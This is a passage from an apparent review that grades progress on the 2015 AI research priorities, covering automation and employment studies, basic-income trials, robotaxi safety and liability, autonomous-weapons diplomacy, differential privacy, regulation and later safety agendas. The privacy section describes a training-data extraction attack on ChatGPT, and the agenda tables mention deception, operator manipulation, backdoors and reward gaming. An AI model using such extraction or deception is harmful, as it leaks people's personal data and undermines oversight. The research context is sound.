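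Acemoglu and Restrepo's "Automation and New Tasks" (2019) used changes in labour's share of income in each US industry to estimate how automation and new tasks had affected demand for labour. Between 1947 and 1987, automation reduced demand by about 0.48% a year by displacing workers from existing tasks, while new tasks raised it by 0.47%. Over the next three decades, the reduction from displacement grew to 0.70% a year and the gain from new tasks fell to 0.35%. These estimates don't come from direct observation of tasks, so part of the change may have other causes, such as growing market power.

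"Robots and Jobs: Evidence from US Labor Markets", by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, provides more direct evidence. They compared 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. An area was more exposed to industrial robots if it specialised in industries that were adopting many of them, such as car manufacturing. To separate the effect of robots from American industries' other troubles, Acemoglu and Restrepo used robot adoption in Europe to predict adoption in the United States. One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

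This design detects local harm well, but it can't measure the national effect without further assumptions, because people elsewhere gain from cheaper cars. The result also doesn't hold everywhere. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that robots in Germany reduced manufacturing employment but that new service jobs made up for the loss.

### Exposure scores and productivity trials

For language models, most researchers now score each task instead of asking about full automation. In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. A task counts fully if the model can do this alone and half if it would need extra software. A job with ten equally important tasks, three of the first kind and four of the second, scores 0.3 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.5. The score doesn't show whether companies will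 use the saved time to cut staff or to produce more.

In 2023 Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals writing tasks and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time and wrote better documents. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied about 5,200 customer service agents as their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour, and beginners improved most. In a trial with 758 consultants, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues also found large gains on most tasks. But on one task that the researchers had chosen because the AI would get it wrong, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to give the right answer.

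By contrast, METR found in early 2025 that experienced developers took 19% longer on programming tasks when they used AI, though they believed it had made them faster. The study involved 16 developers working on software they knew well, and randomly assigned 246 tasks to be done with or without AI. Later data pointed towards a gain, but METR considered that data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back the tasks where it would help most.

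Randomized experiments give good evidence that AI changed how fast people did the tasks tested. They don't show how a whole company's output changes, since faster drafts may wait longer for approval. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of 25,000 workers to official earnings records. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time on average, but had no measurable effect on pay or hours up to 2024.

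### From tasks to national productivity

In 2024, Acemoglu used such results to estimate how much AI would raise American productivity over ten years. By a standard theorem, the gain from small changes is roughly the share of the economy affected multiplied by the average cost saving there, which he calculated by multiplying four numbers.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% |
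| Share of those that companies can profitably automate within ten years | 23% |
| Labour saved on each automated task | 27% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% |

Acemoglu estimated that AI would affect 4.6% of tasks and cut their costs by 14.4%. Multiplying these figures gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07% a year. He reduced this to 0.53% because he expected the remaining tasks to be harder for AI to learn.

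The multiplication is sound, but the inputs could be much higher. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, where a company often has to pay for a custom system, whereas it can use an existing language model for one more task at little cost. The 27% averages early results for writing and customer service. If AI could affect 40% of tasks, companies automated 60% of those, and automation halved the labour each task needed, the same formula would give 6.4%. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's method with other published estimates and got a median of 0.68 percentage points *a year*, about ten times his figure.

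The formula also leaves out new products and faster scientific research. If AI systems can do much of the research that leads to better technology, productivity could keep rising long after companies have automated today's tasks. Sceptics reply that the tasks AI can't do will limit the overall gains. If AI made half of all work free, costs would fall by only half, and further progress on that half would save nothing more. The two sides disagree mainly about how many tasks will remain for people, and trials of current tools can't settle that. Acemoglu's figure is reasonable for 2023 technology that spreads slowly, but probably too low for systems that keep improving.

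### Young workers since 2022

The most closely watched employment data come from ADP, a payroll company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month in firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They found no widespread job loss. Total employment rose by about 6% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by about 4% in the 20% of occupations most exposed to AI.

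The exception is workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report this as a 19% gap, because 89% of the starting level is 19% less than 110% of it. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Their first paper gave 13%, using a different measure. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

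Companies hired fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI but did not dismiss more of them. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them, while employment was steady or rising in those where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google attributed the original finding to higher interest rates. Remote work is another possible cause, since many exposed jobs can be done from home and companies may be reluctant to train beginners remotely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested both explanations, using Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work. The table compares young workers' employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, using firms present since 2018.

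| Differences between occupations taken into account | Gap in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, remote work explains little, and education explains about half. After adjusting for all three, the 95% range runs from about −19 to +3, which is consistent with both no effect and the original gap. The education result is hard to interpret because AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which makes education a less convincing alternative explanation.

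Other problems remain. Employment in more and less exposed occupations diverged during the pandemic, though by November 2022 the more exposed occupations had roughly regained their earlier relative position. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than among ADP's clients, which are larger than the average employer. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, cites other studies in which hiring of young workers in exposed occupations weakened from 2022 in the United States and Britain. If the weakening began before ChatGPT's release late that year, something else must have started it.

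Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive rather than causal, which seems right. The gap has kept growing since interest rates peaked and is largest where AI does the work itself, so AI probably accounts for some of it, but the data don't show how much. The Danish results don't contradict this, since they mainly concern people who already had jobs, while the American decline is in hiring.

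### Markets where algorithms compete

The drafters expected AI to disrupt finance, insurance and consumer markets, and suggested looking for complex markets that rewarded people who understood them. Economists have instead mostly studied particular markets after algorithms arrived. Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simulated sellers using Q-learning could learn to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. When one seller undercut the others, the rest briefly cut their prices and then raised them again.

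Stephanie Assad and colleagues found something similar at German petrol stations, where profit margins rose after competing stations adopted pricing algorithms. They had to infer which stations used the software from shifts in how often they changed their prices, so the evidence is less direct than the simulation but comes from a real market. In mortgage lending, Andreas Fuster and colleagues found that machine learning predicted defaults more accurately but that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to benefit. This fits the drafters' concern that the gains from AI might divide along racial lines.

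### Income without work

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" lists policies such as education reform, apprenticeships, changes to tax and the minimum wage, and a basic income (a regular payment people receive whether or not they work). Several large trials have since tested such payments.

| Place | Payment | Recipients | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 2017–18 | €560 a month for two years | 2,000 unemployed people | About six more days of work in the second year |
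| Kenya, since 2018 | About $22 a month for two or twelve years, or a lump sum | Over 20,000 people in 195 villages | No overall fall; more self-employment |
| Texas and Illinois, 2020–23 | $1,000 a month for three years | 1,000 people on low incomes | Employment 2 points lower; 1.3–1.4 fewer hours a week |
| Germany, 2021–24 | €1,200 a month for three years | 107 people living alone | No measurable change in hours |

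All four trials had a comparison group, but they differ in what they can show. The Finnish government tightened the rules for other unemployed people halfway through, so the extra days of work may not be due to the payment. The German trial was too small to detect a modest change in hours. The American trial, run by the non-profit OpenResearch, provides the clearest estimate for a rich country, because it gave a comparison group of 2,000 randomly chosen people only $50 a month. The Kenyan trial paid whole villages, so researchers could also see how the money affected local businesses, but its results may not apply to rich countries.

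These trials are good evidence that modest payments don't make most people stop working. But they differed from the future the drafters had in mind, because the recipients could still look for work and nobody had to raise taxes on their neighbours to pay them. The trials therefore provide little evidence about how people would live if there were few jobs to find.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" also noted that unemployment "is not the same as leisure", and called for research on its link with unhappiness. In the American trial, the payments reduced stress and improved mental health at first, but the benefit had faded by the second year. To separate the effects of work and income, Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues ran an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, offering some of them paid work and giving others the same amount of money without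 requiring work. Work improved mental health considerably more than cash did, and two-thirds of the workers were willing to continue for a time without pay. People in a refugee camp have few other ways to fill their days, so the effect may be weaker elsewhere. Still, the experiment suggests that replacing lost wages would solve only part of the problem.

Training can help people move to other jobs. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of American programmes that screen applicants and train them for a particular industry, and found that earnings rose by roughly 12% to 34%. These programmes depend on employers who want to hire their graduates, so they would work less well if AI reduced hiring across many industries at once.

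### Measuring what people gain

GDP counts goods and services mostly at the price people pay, so a free chatbot adds little to it however useful it is. One alternative is to ask people how much money they would need to give up a service. In 2019 Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers reported that the median American would want about $17,500 to go without search engines for a year. For other services, such as Facebook, they encouraged honest answers by carrying out some of the offers and paying people who stopped using the service.

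Collis and Brynjolfsson applied the method to generative AI in 2025. About 82 million American adults used it regularly and wanted an average of $98 to give it up for a month. Over a year, that comes to about $96 billion, many times what they paid for it.

Measuring willingness to pay captures benefits that GDP misses, but people may misjudge what is good for them. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US elections. The typical user had asked for about $100 to do so, yet those who left became slightly happier. Willingness to pay also tends to give more weight to rich people's wishes, and a single total can't show who lost a job. National statisticians have therefore favoured using several indicators side by side. The 2025 revision of the international rules for national accounts gives more attention to well-being and records data as an asset.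 That year the UN also appointed an expert group to recommend measures to use alongside GDP.

### Grades

| Question | 2020–2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which jobs AI will automate, and the effect on wages | *active* | *active* |
| Which markets AI will disrupt | *changed* | *changed* |
| Policies for adverse effects | *active* | *active* |
| Economic measures beyond GDP | *active* | *active* |

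Research on jobs passes all four tests. Central banks and governments use the results, and many groups share the same exposure scores. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes several prominent studies that match those scores to employment records. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* includes a dashboard that tracks monthly employment by age and exposure. Brynjolfsson commented on the companion survey in 2015 but was not one of the drafters, and most of the other groups had no part in either text. Economists study how automation affects wages and different kinds of workers, which the drafters also asked about. One could still argue for *changed*, because economists now measure effects as they happen more often than they predict dates, which they largely leave to surveys of AI researchers.

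The market disruption priority counts as *changed* because researchers study how algorithms behave in particular markets and rarely try to identify vulnerable markets in advance. Competition authorities and central banks now have staff working on the subject.

Policy research clearly qualifies as *active*, though most of it would exist without AI. Governments have tested training schemes and cash payments for decades as remedies for poverty and unemployment. Work on measures beyond GDP, which also predates the 2015 list, is *active* because statistical agencies fund it and have begun to change their accounts, but only a small part of it concerns AI.

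## Laws, treaties and road records

The law and ethics items in *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* need a grade for research and a separate note on what lawmakers decided, because the amount of research on a legal question doesn't show whether it has been settled. Scholars have studied autonomous weapons for over a decade, but governments still haven't agreed on a treaty about them. Britain, by contrast, decided who is legally responsible for a self-driving car's mistakes before anyone could buy one there.

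### Driverless cars on the road

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* suggested that if self-driving cars halved America's roughly 40,000 annual road deaths, their makers might get 20,000 lawsuits instead of "20,000 thank-you notes". The families of people killed by a safer car know whom to sue, but nobody can identify the people it has saved.

Neither number is close, because driverless cars still cover so few miles. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the robotaxi company Waymo published one of the largest peer-reviewed comparisons. It covers 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, a distance Americans drive in about nine minutes. It compares Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same areas, using human crash rates taken from police records and adjusted for where Waymo's cars drove.

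| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Injury, at an intersection with another vehicle | 96% lower |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 92% lower |
| Injury, involving a cyclist | 82% lower |
| Any crash with a suspected serious injury or death | 85% lower |

Serious crashes are rare, so the 95% interval for the last row runs from 39% to 99%. The injury figures also assume that about a third of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, an 82% reduction would be about 73%, which is still large. A bigger concern is that Waymo's own staff did the study and Waymo chose where to drive, mostly on city streets in places with little snow. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but not for a sober person with a new car.

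The study can't show whether driverless cars prevent deaths. If a fleet has λ deaths per mile, its chance of driving m miles without one is e^(−λm). Human drivers in America average about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet is no worse, it must drive

m = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death, as Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016.

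Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding, at the University of Central Florida, got a less uniform result in 2024 with a different method, comparing about 2,100 crashes involving automated vehicles with 35,000 involving ordinary ones. Automated vehicles came out safer in most conditions, but their odds of crashing were about five times higher at dawn or dusk and twice as high in turns. The study is weak evidence about robotaxis because it had no mileage data and mixed driverless cars with cars that only assist a driver.

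### Who pays for a crash

Under a 2018 law in Britain, a person injured by a self-driving car can claim from the car's insurer, which can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company answerable to regulators for how each authorised vehicle drives. While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how it drives. The Act aims for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the average driver meets. The government planned to bring the Act fully into force in late 2027.

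The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, also from 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product. People harmed by a defective product do not have to prove that its maker was careless. If technical complexity makes a defect too hard to prove, a court can presume one, and the maker must then rebut the presumption. The directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. In 2025, the European Commission dropped a companion proposal on AI liability.

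The United States has mostly left liability to the states, whose courts apply ordinary law on negligence and defective products. The drafters feared that lawsuits would keep safer cars off the road, but the insurance evidence so far suggests otherwise. A 2024 study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million driverless miles, where human drivers would have had about 26. A maker that pays for this smaller number of crashes can recover the cost in its prices, because its customers need less insurance.

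Companies have faced more trouble over their conduct than over ordinary crashes. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise later admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024. In 2025, a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a fatal crash in which a driver using its Autopilot system had reached for his phone. The jury held Tesla one-third responsible, and Tesla said it would appeal.

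The Tesla case concerns how a car and its driver should share the work, a problem the drafters had listed under control. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton reported in 2017 that drivers in a simulator took between 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers 800 metres in 26 seconds. In a 2019 review of 129 studies, Bo Zhang and colleagues found that people took over more slowly when they were holding a device or looking away from the road, and faster when the warning was a sound or vibration. A 2020 UN regulation on automated lane keeping gives drivers at least ten seconds to take over before the car begins to stop by itself. Robotaxis avoid the problem because they have no driver to hand over to, so they must be able to stop safely on their own.

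### The Moral Machine

The drafters asked how a car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against an almost certain, large material cost. Edmond Awad and colleagues at MIT studied a more dramatic choice in the best-known research on car ethics. On their website, the Moral Machine, visitors choose which of two groups a car with failed brakes will kill. The groups differ in nine respects, including number, age, sex, social status and whether they are crossing legally. Because the site varied these features at random, the researchers could estimate separately how each one affected visitors' choices.

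By 2018 the site had collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. People most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than old ones. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries, and people from countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers. The visitors chose to take part and were disproportionately young men, so the results don't represent whole populations.

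The design also forced people to favor one group over another. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added an option to treat both groups equally in 2020, most people wanted cars to ignore age, sex and status. Germany's ethics commission had already rejected such distinctions in 2017, and a 2021 German law forbids driverless cars to weigh human lives by personal characteristics. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" had asked whether such trade-offs should be the subject of national standards, and Germany now has one.

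Philosophers including Sven Nyholm, Jilles Smids and Johannes Himmelreich objected that the dilemmas misdescribe driving. A real car has uncertain information about what it will hit and how badly, and a car able to choose its victims could usually have braked earlier. The important choices are routine ones, such as whether to slow down near schools. If slowing down added five seconds to each trip and prevented one injury in ten million trips, then over a billion trips it would take 1.4 million hours of passengers' time and prevent 100 injuries. This trade-off is much closer to the drafters' question than the Moral Machine is, and companies make it whenever they set a speed or a following distance. In 2023 Maximilian Geisslinger and colleagues in Munich published a planning algorithm that explicitly distributes such risks among road users, and tested it in 2,000 simulated scenarios.

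The drafters also hoped for computational models of ethical reasoning. Michael and Susan Anderson scored each option by how far it satisfied or violated duties such as preventing harm and respecting a patient's wishes. Their program used cases on which ethicists agreed to infer rules for balancing these duties. It gave readable reasons, but people had to define the duties and score each new situation. Later researchers mostly trained models on human judgements. Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, learned from 1.7 million of them and could judge almost any situation described in a sentence, though its verdict could change with the wording. Developers of current assistants combine written principles with learned values. Engineers still use explicit rules where they can measure every quantity involved, as in Mobileye's formulas for a safe following distance.

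### Autonomous weapons

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. That person may not know what it will hit, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Existing humanitarian law requires armed forces using these weapons to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. The dispute is about whether the weapons also need rules of their own.

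Talks on autonomous weapons began in Geneva in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A formal group of government experts took over in 2017. In 2023 the convention's members asked the group to draft "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. The convention's decisions require consensus, so any of its 128 members can block one.

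The drafters asked how to define "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition with two conditions. The system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it, and at least one person must understand the system well enough to be morally responsible for what it does. A designer could use this definition as a guide, but a weapons inspector would struggle to test whether a system meets it.

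Diplomats chose a different phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which appears in the GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025). An officer might, for example, send a drone to circle an area for three hours and attack anything that resembles an enemy radar. She would exercise judgement when she chose the area, time and target type, but not when the drone fired. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the group's Dutch chair asked delegates whether such indirect control is enough. According to another UN transcript, Turkey said that the agreed wording sets no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control. The phrase won consensus partly because states could keep interpreting it differently.

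They also argued over what counts as such a weapon. In 2026 the chair put the word "identify" back into the draft definition, alongside "select and engage". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains that some feared this would narrow the definition. A government might then escape the rules by having a person confirm what an object is and letting the machine choose when to attack it.

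The final report affirms that compliance with the law requires human judgement and control. But Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, says in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text. The final version leaves out design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability and explainability. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) cites anonymous sources who say American and Russian diplomats revised the text intensively in the last 15 hours. The omission of predictability may matter most, because an officer who sends out a drone for three hours to attack radars controls its attacks only if she can predict what it will treat as a radar.

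Support for a treaty is broad in the UN General Assembly, where, unlike in Geneva, no state has a veto. The Assembly's resolutions on these weapons are not binding. The first passed in 2023 with 152 votes in favour. The vote was 166 to 3 in 2024 (Human Rights Watch, *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations*, 2024) and 164 to 6 in 2025 (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). In October 2026, 163 states backed another resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee.

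The convention's Review Conference in November 2026 was the best chance yet to start negotiating. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed doing so, but their proposal failed. The conference instead gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement. Tegmark, one of the drafters, complained that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue", as AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports. Britain, which had long held that existing law was enough, joined the consensus. Its defence minister Luke Pollard said that people must stay involved when weapons identify, select and attack targets, according to UA.News' *Британія підтримала розробку документа ООН про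 автономну зброю*.

Campaigners could take the treaty to the General Assembly, as supporters of a ban on nuclear weapons did in 2017. No nuclear-armed state has joined that ban, and the main makers of autonomous weapons would probably stay out of this one too. A treaty could still make such weapons harder to buy and more embarrassing to use. Enforcement would be difficult even among members, because a software update can turn a remotely operated drone into an autonomous one that looks the same from outside. A Red Cross working paper, ICRC (2026), proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which would at least give investigators something visible to look for after an attack.

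### Privacy

The drafters thought that the benefits of AI and large datasets would depend partly on protecting privacy. Removing names isn't enough, because someone can often match the remaining details with another dataset. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had proposed a stronger standard in 2006, *differential privacy*. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's record, and let M be a randomised program that publishes results. M satisfies the standard if, for every set S of possible results,

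P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S).

A small ε means nobody can learn much about whether your record was included, whatever else they know. To publish a count with ε = 0.1, a statistician can add random noise with an average size of 1/ε, or 10. One person's record can then make any result at most about 11% more likely. An error of 10 hardly matters when counting people in a city of a million, but it makes the count for a street of 20 useless.

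The US Census Bureau used the method for the 2020 census after testing whether its published 2010 tables could expose individuals. Its researchers reconstructed individual records from the tables, matched them with commercial data, and correctly identified about 52 million people. Critics argued that some of the reconstruction's success was due to chance, and that the noise added by the method could distort the drawing of electoral districts. Alabama sued unsuccessfully to stop the bureau from using it.

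The Bureau published state totals without noise and set ε at 19.61 for its main redistricting file. Since e^19.61 is over 300 million, the formal guarantee is very weak. Real protection is probably better than this worst case, which combines everything an attacker could learn from all the tables. The census shows that choosing ε, and so how much accuracy to give up, is a political decision rather than a mathematical one.

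Language models can memorise and repeat personal details from the web text they are trained on, a problem the 2015 list didn't anticipate. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and it eventually began to output training text instead. With $200 of queries, they extracted over 10,000 memorised passages, some with people's contact details. Developers can limit memorisation by restricting each passage's influence on training and adding noise. Google did this in 2025 with VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights, but it performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. This protection applies to each passage separately, so it is much weaker for someone whose address appears on fifty pages.

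Preventing memorisation wouldn't stop a model from inferring personal details. Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich found in 2023 that GPT-4 could guess details such as a Reddit user's location or income from ordinary comments, with up to 85% accuracy. The drafters' question about AI that interprets surveillance data and emails raises a similar concern. Europe's data protection authorities said in 2024 that developers may sometimes have a legitimate interest in training on personal data, but must justify it case by case. Many of the largest lawsuits over scraping concern copyright, which protects a text's writers but not the people it describes.

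### Regulation and professional ethics

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" suggested six criteria for judging AI policies: whether compliance can be verified, whether the rules can be enforced, and whether the policy reduces risk, avoids stifling useful technology, is likely to be adopted and can adapt. These criteria would suit almost any technology, and there's no sign that legislators took them from the paper, but they do describe the choices that legislators later faced.

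| Criterion | EU AI Act, 2024 | California's SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | Presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations | Covers models above 10²⁶ operations |
| Enforceable | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover for banned practices | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Doesn't stifle | Exempts research; sets up supervised test schemes | Puts the heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million |
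| Adaptable | European Commission can change the threshold | State agency recommends new definitions every year |

The criteria conflict with one another. A regulator can check how much computation a company used far more easily than how dangerous its model is, but a small model trained on a larger one's outputs may be dangerous and still fall below a computation threshold. The need to get a law adopted also limits how well it can meet the other criteria. In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for some catastrophic harms. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It is too early to tell whether SB 53 reduces risk.

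The 2015 list mentioned one new institution, a Federal Robotics Commission, which the law professor Ryan Calo had proposed in 2014. He wanted a small expert body to advise agencies and courts, not a powerful regulator. Congress never created it, and road, aviation and medical regulators still handle AI in their own areas. Part of its proposed job went to a Commerce Department centre that tests advanced models. The centre was founded in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025.

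Professional ethics grew faster. Two AI ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, began in 2018, and FAccT accepted about ten times as many papers in 2022 as in its first year. Many FAccT papers concern fairness. The One Hundred Year Study on AI, which the drafters had cited as newly announced, continues. *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024), written by the study's founder and leaders, recommends audits, incentives to report new capabilities, and diplomacy that includes authoritarian governments.

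Computer scientists have also tried to influence their employers directly. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but the promise was voluntary, and the company dropped it in 2025.

### Grades

| Topic | 2020–2023 | 2026 | Settled rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
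| Liability for autonomous vehicles | *active* | *active* | In Britain and the EU; varies by state in the US |
| Handing control back to a driver | *active* | *active* | Partly, through UN vehicle rules |
| Ethical trade-offs in driving | *active* | *active* | In Germany |
| Computational models of ethical reasoning | *changed* | *changed* | No |
| Autonomous weapons | *active* | *active* | Only general humanitarian law |
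| Privacy | *active* | *active* | General data protection law; unsettled for training data |
| Choosing and judging AI policies | *active* | *active* | In the EU and some US states |
| Federal Robotics Commission | *stalled* | *stalled* | Never created |
| Professional ethics | *active* | *active* | Voluntary codes |

Ethical trade-offs in driving are the most borderline case. The Moral Machine gave researchers a shared dataset and German law put a conclusion into practice, but much of the research was on a question that engineers rarely face. The two kinds of score differ most for autonomous weapons. Lawyers, philosophers and engineers with no tie to the drafters publish on them, governments and foundations pay for the work, and diplomats use its vocabulary. But after twelve years of talks, no treaty defines how much control a person must keep over these weapons.

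## What the list left out

The grades so far cover only the priorities on the 2015 list. Much of today's AI safety research concerns other subjects, such as interpretability, which studies a network's internal activity to work out what the network represents and computes. Later lists of research problems show roughly when researchers began to see these subjects as part of the field.

### The later agendas

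*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sets out five problems, using the example of an imaginary robot that cleans offices. Two of them, safe exploration and scalable oversight, have no close counterpart in the 2015 priorities. Safe exploration would let the robot try different ways of mopping without putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Scalable oversight means supervising a system when it is impractical to check its work often. For example, the robot should throw away a sweet wrapper and keep a stray phone, but it can't ask the staff about every object.

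Taylor and colleagues at MIRI published an agenda of eight topics the same year. In January 2017, Richard Mallah merged both agendas with the 2015 priorities in the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research*, a map with well over a hundred headings. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES), by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, followed in 2020. It pays particular attention to cases where many people share control of many AI systems. In 2021, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a roadmap for large neural networks.

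The three most recent texts were published after ChatGPT's release. In 2024, Usman Anwar and colleagues listed 18 *Foundational Challenges* for language models. Russell and Tegmark helped prepare the 2025 *Singapore Consensus*, a list of research priorities from an international conference. The *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition appeared in February 2026, reviews evidence instead of proposing research, but it shows what a large panel of experts considered important by then.

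| Topic | First of these texts to raise it |
|---|---|
| Secure test-beds for systems of different ability | *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, in one clause |
| Reading a system's beliefs and goals from outside | *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* |
| Detecting an intent to deceive | The same survey |
| Test environments that a system can't recognise | The same survey |
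| Manipulation of a system's own operators | The same survey |
| Trends in computing power | The same survey |
| Scalable oversight | Amodei and colleagues |
| Fairness of automated decisions | Amodei and colleagues, who set it aside |
| Interpreting neural networks in particular | Taylor and colleagues |
| Misuse by a system's own operators | Future of Life Institute, 2017 |
| Shared control of many AI systems | ARCHES, 2020 |
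| Searching a model for unexpected abilities | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| False statements by models | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Manipulation of the public; help with new weapons | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| How abilities change with scale | *Foundational Challenges*, 2024 |
| Whether a model's written reasoning is accurate | *Foundational Challenges*, 2024 |

Research on a topic can begin years before an agenda includes it. Researchers were publishing on fairness before 2015, for example, and on the effects of scale by 2020.

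Hendrycks and colleagues also changed the headings, from verification, validity, security and control to robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Proof, the subject of the first heading in 2015, now got only a remark about robustness certificates. Monitoring was the largest addition. It includes warning people when a model meets something unfamiliar, getting models to state their confidence accurately, and finding hidden behaviour, such as a face-recognition system that someone has secretly trained to open the door to anybody wearing a certain piece of jewellery.

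### One network instead of an agent with parts

The drafters mostly had in mind the modular agents described in Russell's textbook. An engineer could find and read such an agent's utility function, the formula that scores outcomes.

A language model is a single network with no such part. For a text of T words, the text-prediction stage of its training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

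−(1/T) Σₜ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

where P is the probability that the network gave to the word that actually came next. If the text is "water boils at 100 degrees Celsius" and the network gave "Celsius" a probability of 0.8, that word adds about 0.22 to the sum. If it gave 0.01, the word adds 4.6. Predicting well across a large library requires a great deal of knowledge about the world, but nothing in the formula describes what the finished system should try to achieve.

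Developers use the reward from later training on human comparisons, which could be seen as a utility function, only to adjust the model's weights. The released model doesn't use the reward and has only whatever behaviors earned high scores, just as the game-playing agent learned to run to the right instead of to the coin. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that such systems have "neither modularity nor encapsulation", which makes the causes of errors hard to locate.

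This changed what many of the 2015 questions were about.

| Question about an agent with modules | Question about a trained network |
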